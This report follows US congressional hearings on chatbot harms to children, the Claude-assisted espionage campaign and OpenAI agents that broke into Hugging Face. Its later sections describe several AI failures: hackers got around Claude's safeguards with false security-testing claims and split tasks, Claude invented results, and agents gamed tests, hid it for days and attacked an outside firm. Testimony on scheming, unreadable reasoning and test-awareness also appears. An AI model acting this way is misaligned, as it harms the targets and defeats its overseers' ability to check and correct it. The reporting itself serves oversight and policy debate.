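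Doe also said Character.AI had forced her claim into private arbitration. The company relied on a contract that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. Later in the hearing, senators described the cap as an offer of $100, and Doe agreed when Hawley put it that way. But a cap on damages is not a settlement offer, and her prepared account mentioned only the cap.

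All three parents were suing the companies, and their lawsuits had already made many of the details public, though Doe had never told her story in public. The chat logs are good evidence of what the chatbots said but weaker evidence that the children would otherwise have been safe, which is harder to establish. No company attended to dispute the accounts. Hawley said he had asked Zuckerberg to come or send a representative, but Zuckerberg did neither.

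Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children, gave the most systematic evidence. His organization and Stanford Medicine had tested chatbots using accounts registered to fictional 14-year-olds. Even when the testers made obvious references to suicide, Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. Torney said that when his group shared its findings with Meta, only the crisis communications team replied.

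He also cited a survey in which three in four teenagers had used AI companions and only 37 percent of parents knew that their children used AI. These figures indicate how many children could be exposed to a harmful conversation, but they don't measure how many were harmed, and no senator asked for an estimate of that number.

### How the GUARD Act compares with the testimony

Britt asked each witness what one thing companies or Congress could do to make a difference. Doe wanted safeguards in place before a product's release. Garcia wanted age verification to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots. Torney asked for "robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association wanted chatbots to remind young users that they are not talking to a human, and to stop calling themselves therapists.

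Hawley introduced the Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act the following month. *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office, lists its main provisions: a ban on AI companions for minors and a requirement that chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor qualified professionals. The bill would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others.

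These provisions closely match what Torney, Garcia and Prinstein had requested, but differ from the remedy that the senators leading the hearing were promoting that afternoon. Durbin, the ranking member, was working on the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies for harm caused by their systems, and Hawley called access to the courts "the reform we ought to start with." This suggests, though not conclusively, that the hearing influenced the GUARD Act's contents as well as its timing. The American Psychological Association had already issued a health advisory and complained to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots posing as professionals, so Hawley's staff could have found some of these ideas without a hearing.

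The parents remained part of the campaign for the bill. K-12 Dive reported that Hawley mentioned Setzer's death at the markup on April 30, 2026. Parents watched the vote. Senator Blumenthal thanked them for taking "some good from the pain that they have suffered," according to his office's *Blumenthal Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots*. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the committee had approved the bill despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry."

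The hearing more clearly led to Hawley's next investigation. Two days later, he asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap for their communications about chatbot policies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Hawley (2025) told Zuckerberg that recent testimony had expanded the scope of the investigation. BABL AI reported that Meta turned over some materials. It is unclear what the other companies produced.

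In written questions, Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asked what barriers the platforms placed on independent research. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, answered that the platforms' terms of service created significant legal uncertainty for testers. A company could therefore discourage the kind of research that had provided the hearing's broadest evidence.

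The House Energy and Commerce Committee's oversight subcommittee held its hearing on November 18, 2025. It heard from two psychiatrists, Marlynn Wei and John Torous, and a Stanford privacy researcher, Jennifer King. The GUARD Act was already before the Senate, so the hearing could not have prompted it.

### What changed at the companies

OpenAI began making promises before the Senate hearing. Raine said that on the day his family sued in August, the company admitted its systems were flawed, and that it had asked for 120 days to think about improvements. In early September, OpenAI said it would add parental controls to ChatGPT, and it released them on September 29. The lawsuit is more likely than the hearing to have prompted these promises.

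On the morning of the hearing, Altman published a post about teenagers' safety, freedom and privacy. Hawley held it up and said it had "just coincidentally" appeared that day. A year earlier, OpenAI had announced changes to its safety committee the day before the former insiders testified. The timing in both cases suggests that hearings affect when OpenAI announces safety measures, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have adopted the measures without the hearings.

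Character.AI made the largest change for minors, announcing in late October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. It was also facing lawsuits from Garcia, Doe and others, and Hawley had just introduced a bill that would ban much of its service for minors. The hearing probably added to the pressure, but there is no good way to separate its effect from the rest.

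Plaintiffs have since obtained concessions from technology companies that Congress has not. Character.AI settled multiple lawsuits in January 2026, including Garcia's, according to NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026). NPR counted at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a settlement with the states worth up to about $17 billion. The deal, which still needed court approval, restricts how minors use Facebook and Instagram and requires stronger age checks, according to Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*.

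States also legislated sooner. California passed a chatbot law, SB 243, in 2025, and several states modeled bills on it the following year. NPR found that technology companies had heavily influenced many state bills, and that some of the laws enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. This fits Harris's 2024 Senate testimony about lobbyists weakening state bills.

### The case against age checks

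To exclude minors, a company usually has to check the ages of all its users, including adults, perhaps by asking for an identity document or a face scan. This makes it harder to use a chatbot anonymously and gives the company more sensitive data to protect.

Civil liberties groups and privacy advocates objected to the GUARD Act's broad wording, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Ambrose (2026), of the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that policymakers should not copy age verification and blanket bans from social media bills. Ambrose preferred parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, so that children could still use beneficial tools.

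The parents' testimony partly supports this criticism, but it also shows a weakness in the alternative. Raine said he would not want a chatbot to speak to a 20-year-old as it had to his son, and an age limit would not prevent that. In March 2026, a family sued Google over the suicide of a 36-year-old man who had developed a relationship with its Gemini chatbot. Google responded that AI models "are not perfect" and that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. Parental controls had not protected Doe's son, and they do little for parents who do not know their child uses a chatbot. Raine considered such controls "the very, very minimum" and wanted chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide or self-harm with minors.

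Restrictions on chatbots also face a free-speech objection. Garcia testified that Character.AI had claimed First Amendment protection for its chatbots' messages, and that the court had so far rejected the argument. Prinstein told senators that the problem was the products' design, which was meant to keep children engaged, and not their content. That distinction is easier to apply to a social media notification than to a chatbot, whose main function is to produce words. A ban on companion chatbots would be harder to defend than a narrow rule against encouraging self-harm, because it would also restrict many harmless conversations.

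### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The GUARD Act was ready for a full Senate vote after April 30. On the day of the markup, Senator Britt's office (2026) published her appeal to both parties' leaders to bring it to the floor quickly. The Senate had not scheduled a vote by May 4, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026), and does not appear to have held one since.

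Other members introduced competing proposals. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, and News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes another bill, announced in July. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee approved three bills on AI and children along with the broader Kids Online Safety Act, according to its release, *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

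| Bill | What it would do | Furthest step found |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose what they are | Senate Judiciary approved it, April 30 |
| CHATBOT Act | Create family accounts and require parental consent for teenagers' accounts | Senate Commerce approved it, August 5 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long chatbots remember them | Senate Commerce approved it, August 5 |
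| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Address privacy and safety risks in AI toys | Senate Commerce approved it, August 5 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Set federal safety and privacy rules for chatbot providers | Introduced in June |
| Kim–Husted bill | Require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children | Introduced in July |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Make online platforms take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors | Senate Commerce approved it, August 5; blocked on the floor, September 30 |
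| KIDS Act | Combine parts of 14 online safety bills, without that duty of care | House passed it, June 29 |

After a long debate, the committee kept the Youth AI Privacy Act's default 30-day limit on how long a chatbot could retain a minor's personal information. Parents could extend the limit. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, opposed an amendment to remove the limit, warning that chatbots could otherwise build a permanent memory of what children told them.

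Such bills can face obstacles after leaving committee, as the Kids Online Safety Act did. The Senate passed a version 91–3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In June 2026, the House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, 266–117, without the duty of care that Blackburn and Blumenthal regarded as essential. When Blumenthal tried to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent on September 30, Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, Biometric Update reported in *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*.

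Paul argued that companies would remove lawful speech to avoid liability, and Ibrahim (2026) made a similar argument in *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt*. The American Civil Liberties Union opposes both chambers' versions. The Senate bill says it does not require age verification, but the Congressional Research Service expects that some companies would adopt it anyway to determine which users the law protects.

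Forty-five state and territorial attorneys general urged Congress on November 3 to pass the Senate version. Democrats had won both chambers by December 1, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the prospects for technology policy. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new members take office in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The GUARD Act has sponsors in both parties, so it could still pass under the new majority.

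### Why this testimony moved a bill faster

In 2024, Saunders had asked senators to act on a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure they could not check. In 2025, the parents could point to particular children, companies and conversations, and Hawley could put a chatbot's messages on a poster. Senators could conclude that a company should not offer such a product to a child without understanding how a language model works or taking a position on when AGI would arrive.

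The remedy was also familiar. Blackburn observed that the law already keeps children from buying alcohol, tobacco and firearms. Congress would have to invent much more to license AI developers or audit their most advanced models. A ban on AI companions for minors also probably threatens less of the large AI companies' revenue than licensing or audits would, although Hawley's account of the lobbying suggests the industry still thought it worth opposing.

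Another reason is that the senators already agreed. Durbin recalled that the Judiciary Committee, when he chaired it, had voted unanimously to address online threats to children after hearing from families. Blackburn and Blumenthal had been working on the Kids Online Safety Act for three years. The parents gave an existing coalition a new product to regulate, whereas the AI insiders of 2024 had to build support for much less familiar ideas. Despite plenty of grandstanding at the hearing, where Blackburn called Meta's representatives "chickens" and read out her office telephone number twice, the committee voted unanimously for a bill.

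But the advantage seems to have ended at the committee stage. Prinstein had warned the full Judiciary Committee about social media in 2023, and told senators two years later that he had seen little federal action. Sympathy for the families did not settle the dispute over the duty of care or get the GUARD Act time on the Senate floor. Two weeks before he blocked the Kids Online Safety Act, Paul had stopped a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection stopped each bill, even though the Kids Online Safety Act had 75 cosponsors and years of testimony from families, while the kill switch bill dealt with a danger that was still mostly hypothetical.

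## What did Congress do after AI agents were used for state espionage?

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign. The company first suspected the activity in mid-September, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. House members questioned the company in December and took up AI and cybersecurity again in June 2026. Most of the measures they discussed would help defenders, and few would place new requirements on AI developers.

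### What Claude did

The hackers picked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude looked for weaknesses in the targets' systems, tried to break in, and sorted the information it obtained according to intelligence value. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation.

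Anthropic prohibits this use of Claude and has safeguards against it. The hackers got around these safeguards partly by telling Claude they were running legitimate security tests. They also divided the work among many accounts, so each task looked harmless by itself.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gave Congress a detailed account under oath, published in the House Homeland Security Committee's official hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He preliminarily estimated that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. This roughly fits the top of Anthropic's range, where people still do 10 percent of the work and each can accomplish as much as ten could before. If they do 20 percent, each can accomplish only as much as five. The percentages appear to count tasks rather than hours,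 and the operators had to spend time checking Claude's results because it sometimes invented login details or claimed successes it had not had.

People also made the important decisions, including whether Claude could move from searching to attacking and whether it could use stolen login details. Graham said the campaign applied existing techniques at scale and involved no fundamentally new ones. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, by contrast, the agents acted without a human attacker.

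### How strong was the evidence?

Graham gave three reasons for blaming China. Anthropic had technical evidence from the network that the hackers used to hide their location, the targets resembled those that China was known to pursue, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Another government could imitate the schedule and the choice of targets, so the network evidence, which Graham did not describe in detail, probably matters most.

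Anthropic had a good reason to keep some of this private, since publishing it could teach attackers how to avoid detection. Graham said the company had shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI labs. Those partners could check at least part of the account, but none of them told the committee what they had found.

The other witnesses supported Anthropic's account only indirectly. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, relied on Anthropic's own report when he told members that AI could coordinate a whole attack. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, said that Google had found malicious software that used AI models to change its behavior while running. He wrote in his prepared statement that hackers were "experimenting with" such software, but told members that they were "deploying" it. Either version suggests that attackers were using AI in new ways, but neither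 confirms what happened in the campaign against the 30 targets Anthropic reported.

Some members made stronger claims than Anthropic did. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said China had launched the first known AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". In his written testimony, Graham described the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Some of the companies may have been American, but he identified no American victims. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said the attack showed that complex campaigns could proceed with "little to no human interaction", although Claude had needed approval at several points. Graham did not correct either of them.

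### The December hearing

On November 26, Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify (Axios, *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, 2025). His letter commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, according to CyberScoop. In a parallel letter, the committee (2025) asked Eddy Zervigon, chief executive of the encryption company Quantum Xchange, to confirm his attendance by December 3, but did not subpoena him.

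Graham appeared instead of Amodei at the December 17 hearing. It also covered quantum computing and cloud services, but members concentrated on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

Magaziner asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to detect the attack. Graham replied that the attackers had used a hidden network, split the work into small pieces and falsely claimed to be testing security. Magaziner thought a request to find vulnerabilities should trigger an immediate warning. But defenders make the same request every day, so a warning each time would mostly catch legitimate users. A suspicious pattern across many accounts would be a better signal, but it takes longer to recognize.

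Graham also wrote in his testimony that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and added new detection methods over the ten days after it discovered the campaign. He did not say when the company closed the last account, and no member asked. If it closed that account near the end of the ten days, the hackers could have had access for more than three weeks after their first confirmed attack.

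Graham could not answer two members' questions about the Department of Homeland Security. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see when attackers misused AI tools. Graham said he was not familiar with what specifically they could see. Brecheen wanted to thank the officials who had worked with Anthropic and asked which part of the department they belonged to. Graham offered to follow up. In his written testimony, he said that Anthropic had coordinated with "authorities" but did not name them. The committee oversees the department, yet its members could not tell from the hearing whether the department had played any part in the response.

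### What the witnesses wanted

Graham asked Congress to give CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, a permanent legal basis, as his colleague Jack Clark had three months earlier. He also wanted AI companies and the government to have better channels for warning each other about attacks, and defenders to use AI more. In his written testimony, he also proposed "light-touch guardrails" to encourage the largest developers to disclose their safety practices and test results.

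CAISI already tested Anthropic's models before release. In a disclosure form for the hearing, Graham (2025) described this arrangement and a similar one with the UK AI Security Institute as voluntary and unpaid. Making CAISI permanent would not by itself require any developer to submit a model.

Graham also used the campaign to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Because the hackers had to use an American model, he wrote, Anthropic could detect them, stop them and warn the government. If China could train equally capable models, he argued, it could attack without any American company noticing. Coates agreed with much of this argument. But the campaign also showed that a Chinese group could get the benefits of an American model by opening accounts, without buying advanced chips.

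Democrats took up the export argument because President Trump had recently agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Magaziner invited any witness or colleague to defend the decision, and nobody did. He then asked whether the country needed baseline safety standards for commercial AI products. Hansen described a security framework that Google had published, which other companies could choose to use. Magaziner ended his turn without asking whether the standards should be mandatory.

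Coates explained why attackers might benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Finding more flaws will not help a hospital that cannot fix the ones it already knows about. He cited a Verizon report on network edge devices, the equipment that connects an organization to the internet. Organizations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the vulnerabilities in these devices, and the median repair took 32 days. Attackers could begin mass-exploiting the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of known threats in a median of five days.

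Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, proposed a ten-year extension of a 2015 law that was due to expire at the end of January. The law encourages companies to share information about cyber threats by protecting them from liability when they do, but it does not require them to. Coates and Hansen supported a long-term renewal.

The record includes written questions from only one member, James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat. He asked Graham how AI safety measures could keep up with quantum computing, and Graham largely repeated his recommendations. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the other subcommittee, had proposed a bipartisan working group that would include the witnesses and report to Congress. It is unclear whether the group ever met.

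### The June 2026 hearing

By June, members were worried about a more capable model, Anthropic's Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic shared it with about 50 large companies before any public release so they could repair their systems. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order that called for classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary arrangement for giving the government early access to the models.

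Ogles's subcommittee met two days later. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) contains a transcript. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sent a witness. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, came closest to representing them. Both companies support the nonprofit, along with Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Meserole told members he would not advocate particular policies.

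The main disagreement was over whether the government should have to check powerful models before release. Magaziner praised Anthropic for giving defenders a head start with Mythos but asked what would have happened if the company had sold the model to the highest bidder. He thought a voluntary system left the country "crossing our fingers" that the next developer would also behave responsibly.

Jack Cable, chief executive of the software security company Corridor and a former CISA adviser, preferred the voluntary approach. He argued that wide access would help defenders use the new models before attackers did. He also said that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were only a couple of months behind the best closed ones, so holding back a single model would not keep its capabilities from attackers for long. This did not answer Magaziner's question about what would stop a developer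 from selling to an enemy. A delay of a couple of months could also be valuable to a bank or power company racing to repair its systems.

But even a mandatory review might give defenders too little time. Magaziner understood the executive order to provide for a 30-day review, slightly shorter than the median repair time Coates had cited in December. Cable said software makers had fixed only 6 percent of the 1,500 vulnerabilities Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos. He wanted Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar nonprofit to rewrite important open-source software so that whole categories of flaws would disappear. His company sells tools for writing secure code, so he had a commercial interest in emphasizing prevention, but the repair figures support that emphasis.

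Sandra Joyce, who leads Google's threat intelligence group, gave members another reason not to concentrate on the newest models. Google had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop a way of exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and the criminals had not needed a model like Mythos. Joyce said AI was too important not to regulate and "too important not to regulate well". When Ogles asked how, she did not propose a specific rule, but she supported grants to help operators of critical infrastructure pay for security.

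Meserole's most concrete request was for clearer antitrust guidance. He said Chinese developers were using distillation to copy American models' capabilities without their safeguards, and that the gap between leading American and foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months. His organization's members had discussed how to identify distillation but not how to stop it, because they feared that cooperation among competitors might break antitrust law. Ogles was receptive and invited the witnesses to send him suggestions.

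Ogles and Cable also wanted more American open-weight models to compete with China's. That goal is hard to reconcile with Ogles's warning about foreign developers stripping out safeguards, since anyone who downloads an American open-weight model can try to do the same.

Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, was more worried about what the American government would do with AI. He said the executive order did not prevent agencies from using early access to find software flaws and keep them secret for spying. The National Security Agency had kept one such flaw, EternalBlue, secret for that purpose, and other attackers later exploited it. He and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted federal agents to need a warrant before searching for Americans' messages in data collected under Section 702, a foreign surveillance law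 that was about to expire.

### Duties for developers or help for defenders?

The measures discussed at the two hearings show how much of the effort went into cyber defense.

| Measure | What it would do | New duty on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 executive order | Test models' cyber capabilities and arrange early government access | No, developers could choose whether to take part |
| Renewal of the 2015 information-sharing law | Protect companies that share threat information | No |
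| PILLAR Act | Help state and local governments pay for cybersecurity | No |
| Securing Open Source Software Act | Strengthen CISA's work on open-source software | No |
| Chip export bill | Stop sales of advanced AI chips to China | No, the duty would fall on chip sellers |
| Mandatory vetting, which Magaziner favored | Review frontier models before release | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices | Yes, under state law |

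The chip bill had passed a House committee but had not reached the floor by June. Ramirez cited SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had just sent to the governor, as a reason for Congress not to override state laws. She also said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them.

The emphasis on defense partly reflects the jurisdiction of House Homeland Security, which oversees CISA and not the AI industry. It also makes practical sense, because a repaired system is harder to attack with any model, including a Chinese one that American safety rules would not cover. But even with better defenses, Congress would need another way to learn when someone has misused an American model. Ramirez praised laws in New York and California that require developers to report safety incidents, but no member at either hearing proposed a federal duty to report a campaign like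 GTG-1002.

Congress therefore depended on Anthropic to detect the campaign, investigate it and decide to publish. The company also supplied much of the testimony. Two weeks before Graham appeared, its head of national security testified to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Anthropic had something to lose by admitting that spies had misused its product, which makes the basic story more believable. But the story also supported its case for chip controls and showed how capable Claude was.

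Members had reason to treat Anthropic gently, since a company that expects a hostile hearing may not disclose its next discovery. They could still have asked for the evidence behind the 80 to 90 percent estimate, in private if necessary. Ogles said in June that the committee had held roundtables and briefings with leading AI labs, so members may have seen more than the public did. The victims and the government agencies that Anthropic notified would have been better placed to confirm its account. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, had said in December that he hoped to question CISA officials soon, but none testified at the June hearing.

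## What did the Senate learn about rogue AI agents in September 2026?

In July 2026, a month after the House hearing on AI and cybersecurity, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. On September 30, five witnesses testified under oath about the break-in before a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. Much of their testimony about it was already public, and senators argued mainly about what to do next.

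### The break-in at Hugging Face

Chris Painter is president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and had helped investigate the incident. According to Liu, he testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 1,200 joined a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 helped compromise Hugging Face.

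That is 7 percent of all agents, but well over half of those on the board. Painter's totals don't show whether the other 8,800 agents knew about the board and stayed away or never came across it. If they knew about it, most of the agents behaved roughly as OpenAI wanted. Otherwise, the 7 percent figure is much less reassuring.

OpenAI first said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, and that the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. Days of concealment are harder to blame on a badly designed test than a single theft of answers, because concealment suggests that the agents had some idea of what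 OpenAI would object to.

Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, told senators that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned tasks. He said they had apparently received some alignment training, which is meant to make a model's goals match its developer's, and had scored reasonably well on alignment tests. If so, OpenAI could not have predicted the attack from those scores.

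### The September letters

At a hearing the week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington cited it when she asked about federal testing of AI models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The formal demands for information came in September, after outside researchers had published their findings.

OpenAI had given two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days to study the incident. They published a 91-page report in late August. Platformer pointed out that no law had required OpenAI to disclose so much detail. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* gives the report's full title, which includes the word "brief".

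In a September 9 letter to Altman, Hawley said OpenAI had "redacted many important details" and had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected rogue behavior, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. He asked 16 questions and demanded records on the company's policies and its handling of the agents. His most serious allegation, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, was that OpenAI knew about the agents' behavior but let them keep working for weeks before the attack. Judging that allegation would require knowing who at OpenAI had seen the warning signs and how clear they were at the time.

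Blumenthal wrote separately the same day, asking about reports of wider attempts by OpenAI's agents to evade safeguards. His deadline was September 24, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley questioned the witnesses at his own hearing on September 30, the day before OpenAI's answers to him were due.

Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, instead called on Altman to immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Agency specialists could probably do more with technical records than a senator's staff could. An OpenAI spokesperson responded to the inquiries by calling the incident a warning about more capable AI and pointing to the detailed report the company had already published.

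Other warnings were in the news that week. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had just resigned in protest, and Hawley's letter cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Investigators couldn't check that forecast, though they could reconstruct the incident that the letter also described. Hawley was more cautious at the hearing. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Hawley was unsure AI would lead to human extinction but was deeply concerned about cyberattacks by AI agents.

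### Geoffrey Hinton's closed briefing

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, arranged a private briefing on September 16 for senators of both parties. The main speaker was Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* also listed the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, and reported that the three would have an hour.

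The briefing was private, so outsiders can't check what the speakers claimed or whether anyone challenged them. The briefing also can't be the reason for Sanders's position, because he had announced a bill to ban superintelligence the week before.

### How much of the testimony was new?

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists no witnesses from AI developers, and Altman had declined to attend. The witnesses could explain the published findings and give their own judgment, but none could say what OpenAI's managers had known in July.

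| Testimony on September 30 | What was public before |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used a message board and 700 joined the attack | Hawley's September 9 letter gave both figures |
| The agents tried to hide their behavior | The same letter said so |
| Investigators had only six days | Platformer had reported this |
| AI agents had misbehaved at several companies | METR had documented 44 incidents in May |
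| There were several rogue swarms at OpenAI | Press reports had described related incidents inside the company |
| One model's reasoning was partly unreadable | Researchers had observed this in 2025 |

Blaze Media's *As AI panic spreads, Josh Hawley launches federal investigation* (2026) summarized the figures in Hawley's letter. The summary doesn't include the total of 10,000 agents, which Painter may have taken from the August reports.

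Kokotajlo went furthest beyond the official accounts, saying that there had been several rogue swarms, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure, and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of the incidents. He left OpenAI in 2024, so he did not see these events himself, and he named no source in his spoken statement. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), an OpenAI employee had told Time that related incidents had "been happening for a while." This supports his claim that there were other incidents, but not his account of how serious they were.

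### Painter on disclosure

Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems." He wanted companies and the government to publish more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents do things nobody wanted. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported Painter's explanation that agents are difficult to supervise because they can now complete tasks that would take a human expert days, and they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't follow them in detail. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

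Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents would never become public. In July, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had argued, according to CNAS's summary, that a company is under more pressure to disclose an incident that hurts someone else than one contained in its own systems. Hugging Face was an outside victim and could have gone public by itself, but there is no outside victim to do so when an agent damages only its developer's network.

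Anthropic and Meta had also reported breaches by their agents since July, but the Senate's investigation of OpenAI could make companies less willing to report future breaches. Requiring every developer to report breaches would give companies less choice about disclosure, if someone could check whether the reports were complete.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, METR had already called for more than reports. It proposed that companies log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The researchers would be able to run the models and examine the training data to work out why the agents had misbehaved. METR would be an obvious candidate for that work, but the proposal also addresses the main limitation of its own six-day investigation.

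### Hobbhahn on deception and unreadable reasoning

Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) described scheming as models knowingly deceiving humans to pursue their own goals while hiding their capabilities and intentions. He compared it to an insider threat, such as an employee who seems helpful but secretly works against the company.

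Hobbhahn argued that models were improving faster than the methods for controlling them. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic also said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. These figures support his claim about capabilities, although optimizing code is a narrow task with an easily measured result. They don't measure progress on control, so they alone can't show how fast the gap is growing.

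Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how soon AI systems would communicate in ways that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn answered. He was referring to a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. Researchers studying an OpenAI model in 2025 had found reasoning that was not entirely in English and that people could not fully understand. Hobbhahn said there was no reliable technical solution yet. Developers could train other models to translate the reasoning, but he considered that "very brittle."

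His answer could mislead, because the researchers had found partly unreadable reasoning in one model, and investigators still learned a good deal about the July attack from what the agents wrote. Kokotajlo said, more precisely, that for several years people had been able to understand models fairly well by reading their chain of thought, and that this period seemed to be ending. If he is right, investigators of a future incident may have much less to work with than METR did.

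Both men also warned that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. Kokotajlo expected that a model's behavior in tests would soon reveal almost nothing about how it would behave in new situations. That would be a serious problem for a bill by Hawley and Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so tests can still expose dangerous behavior, even if a good score doesn't prove a model is safe.

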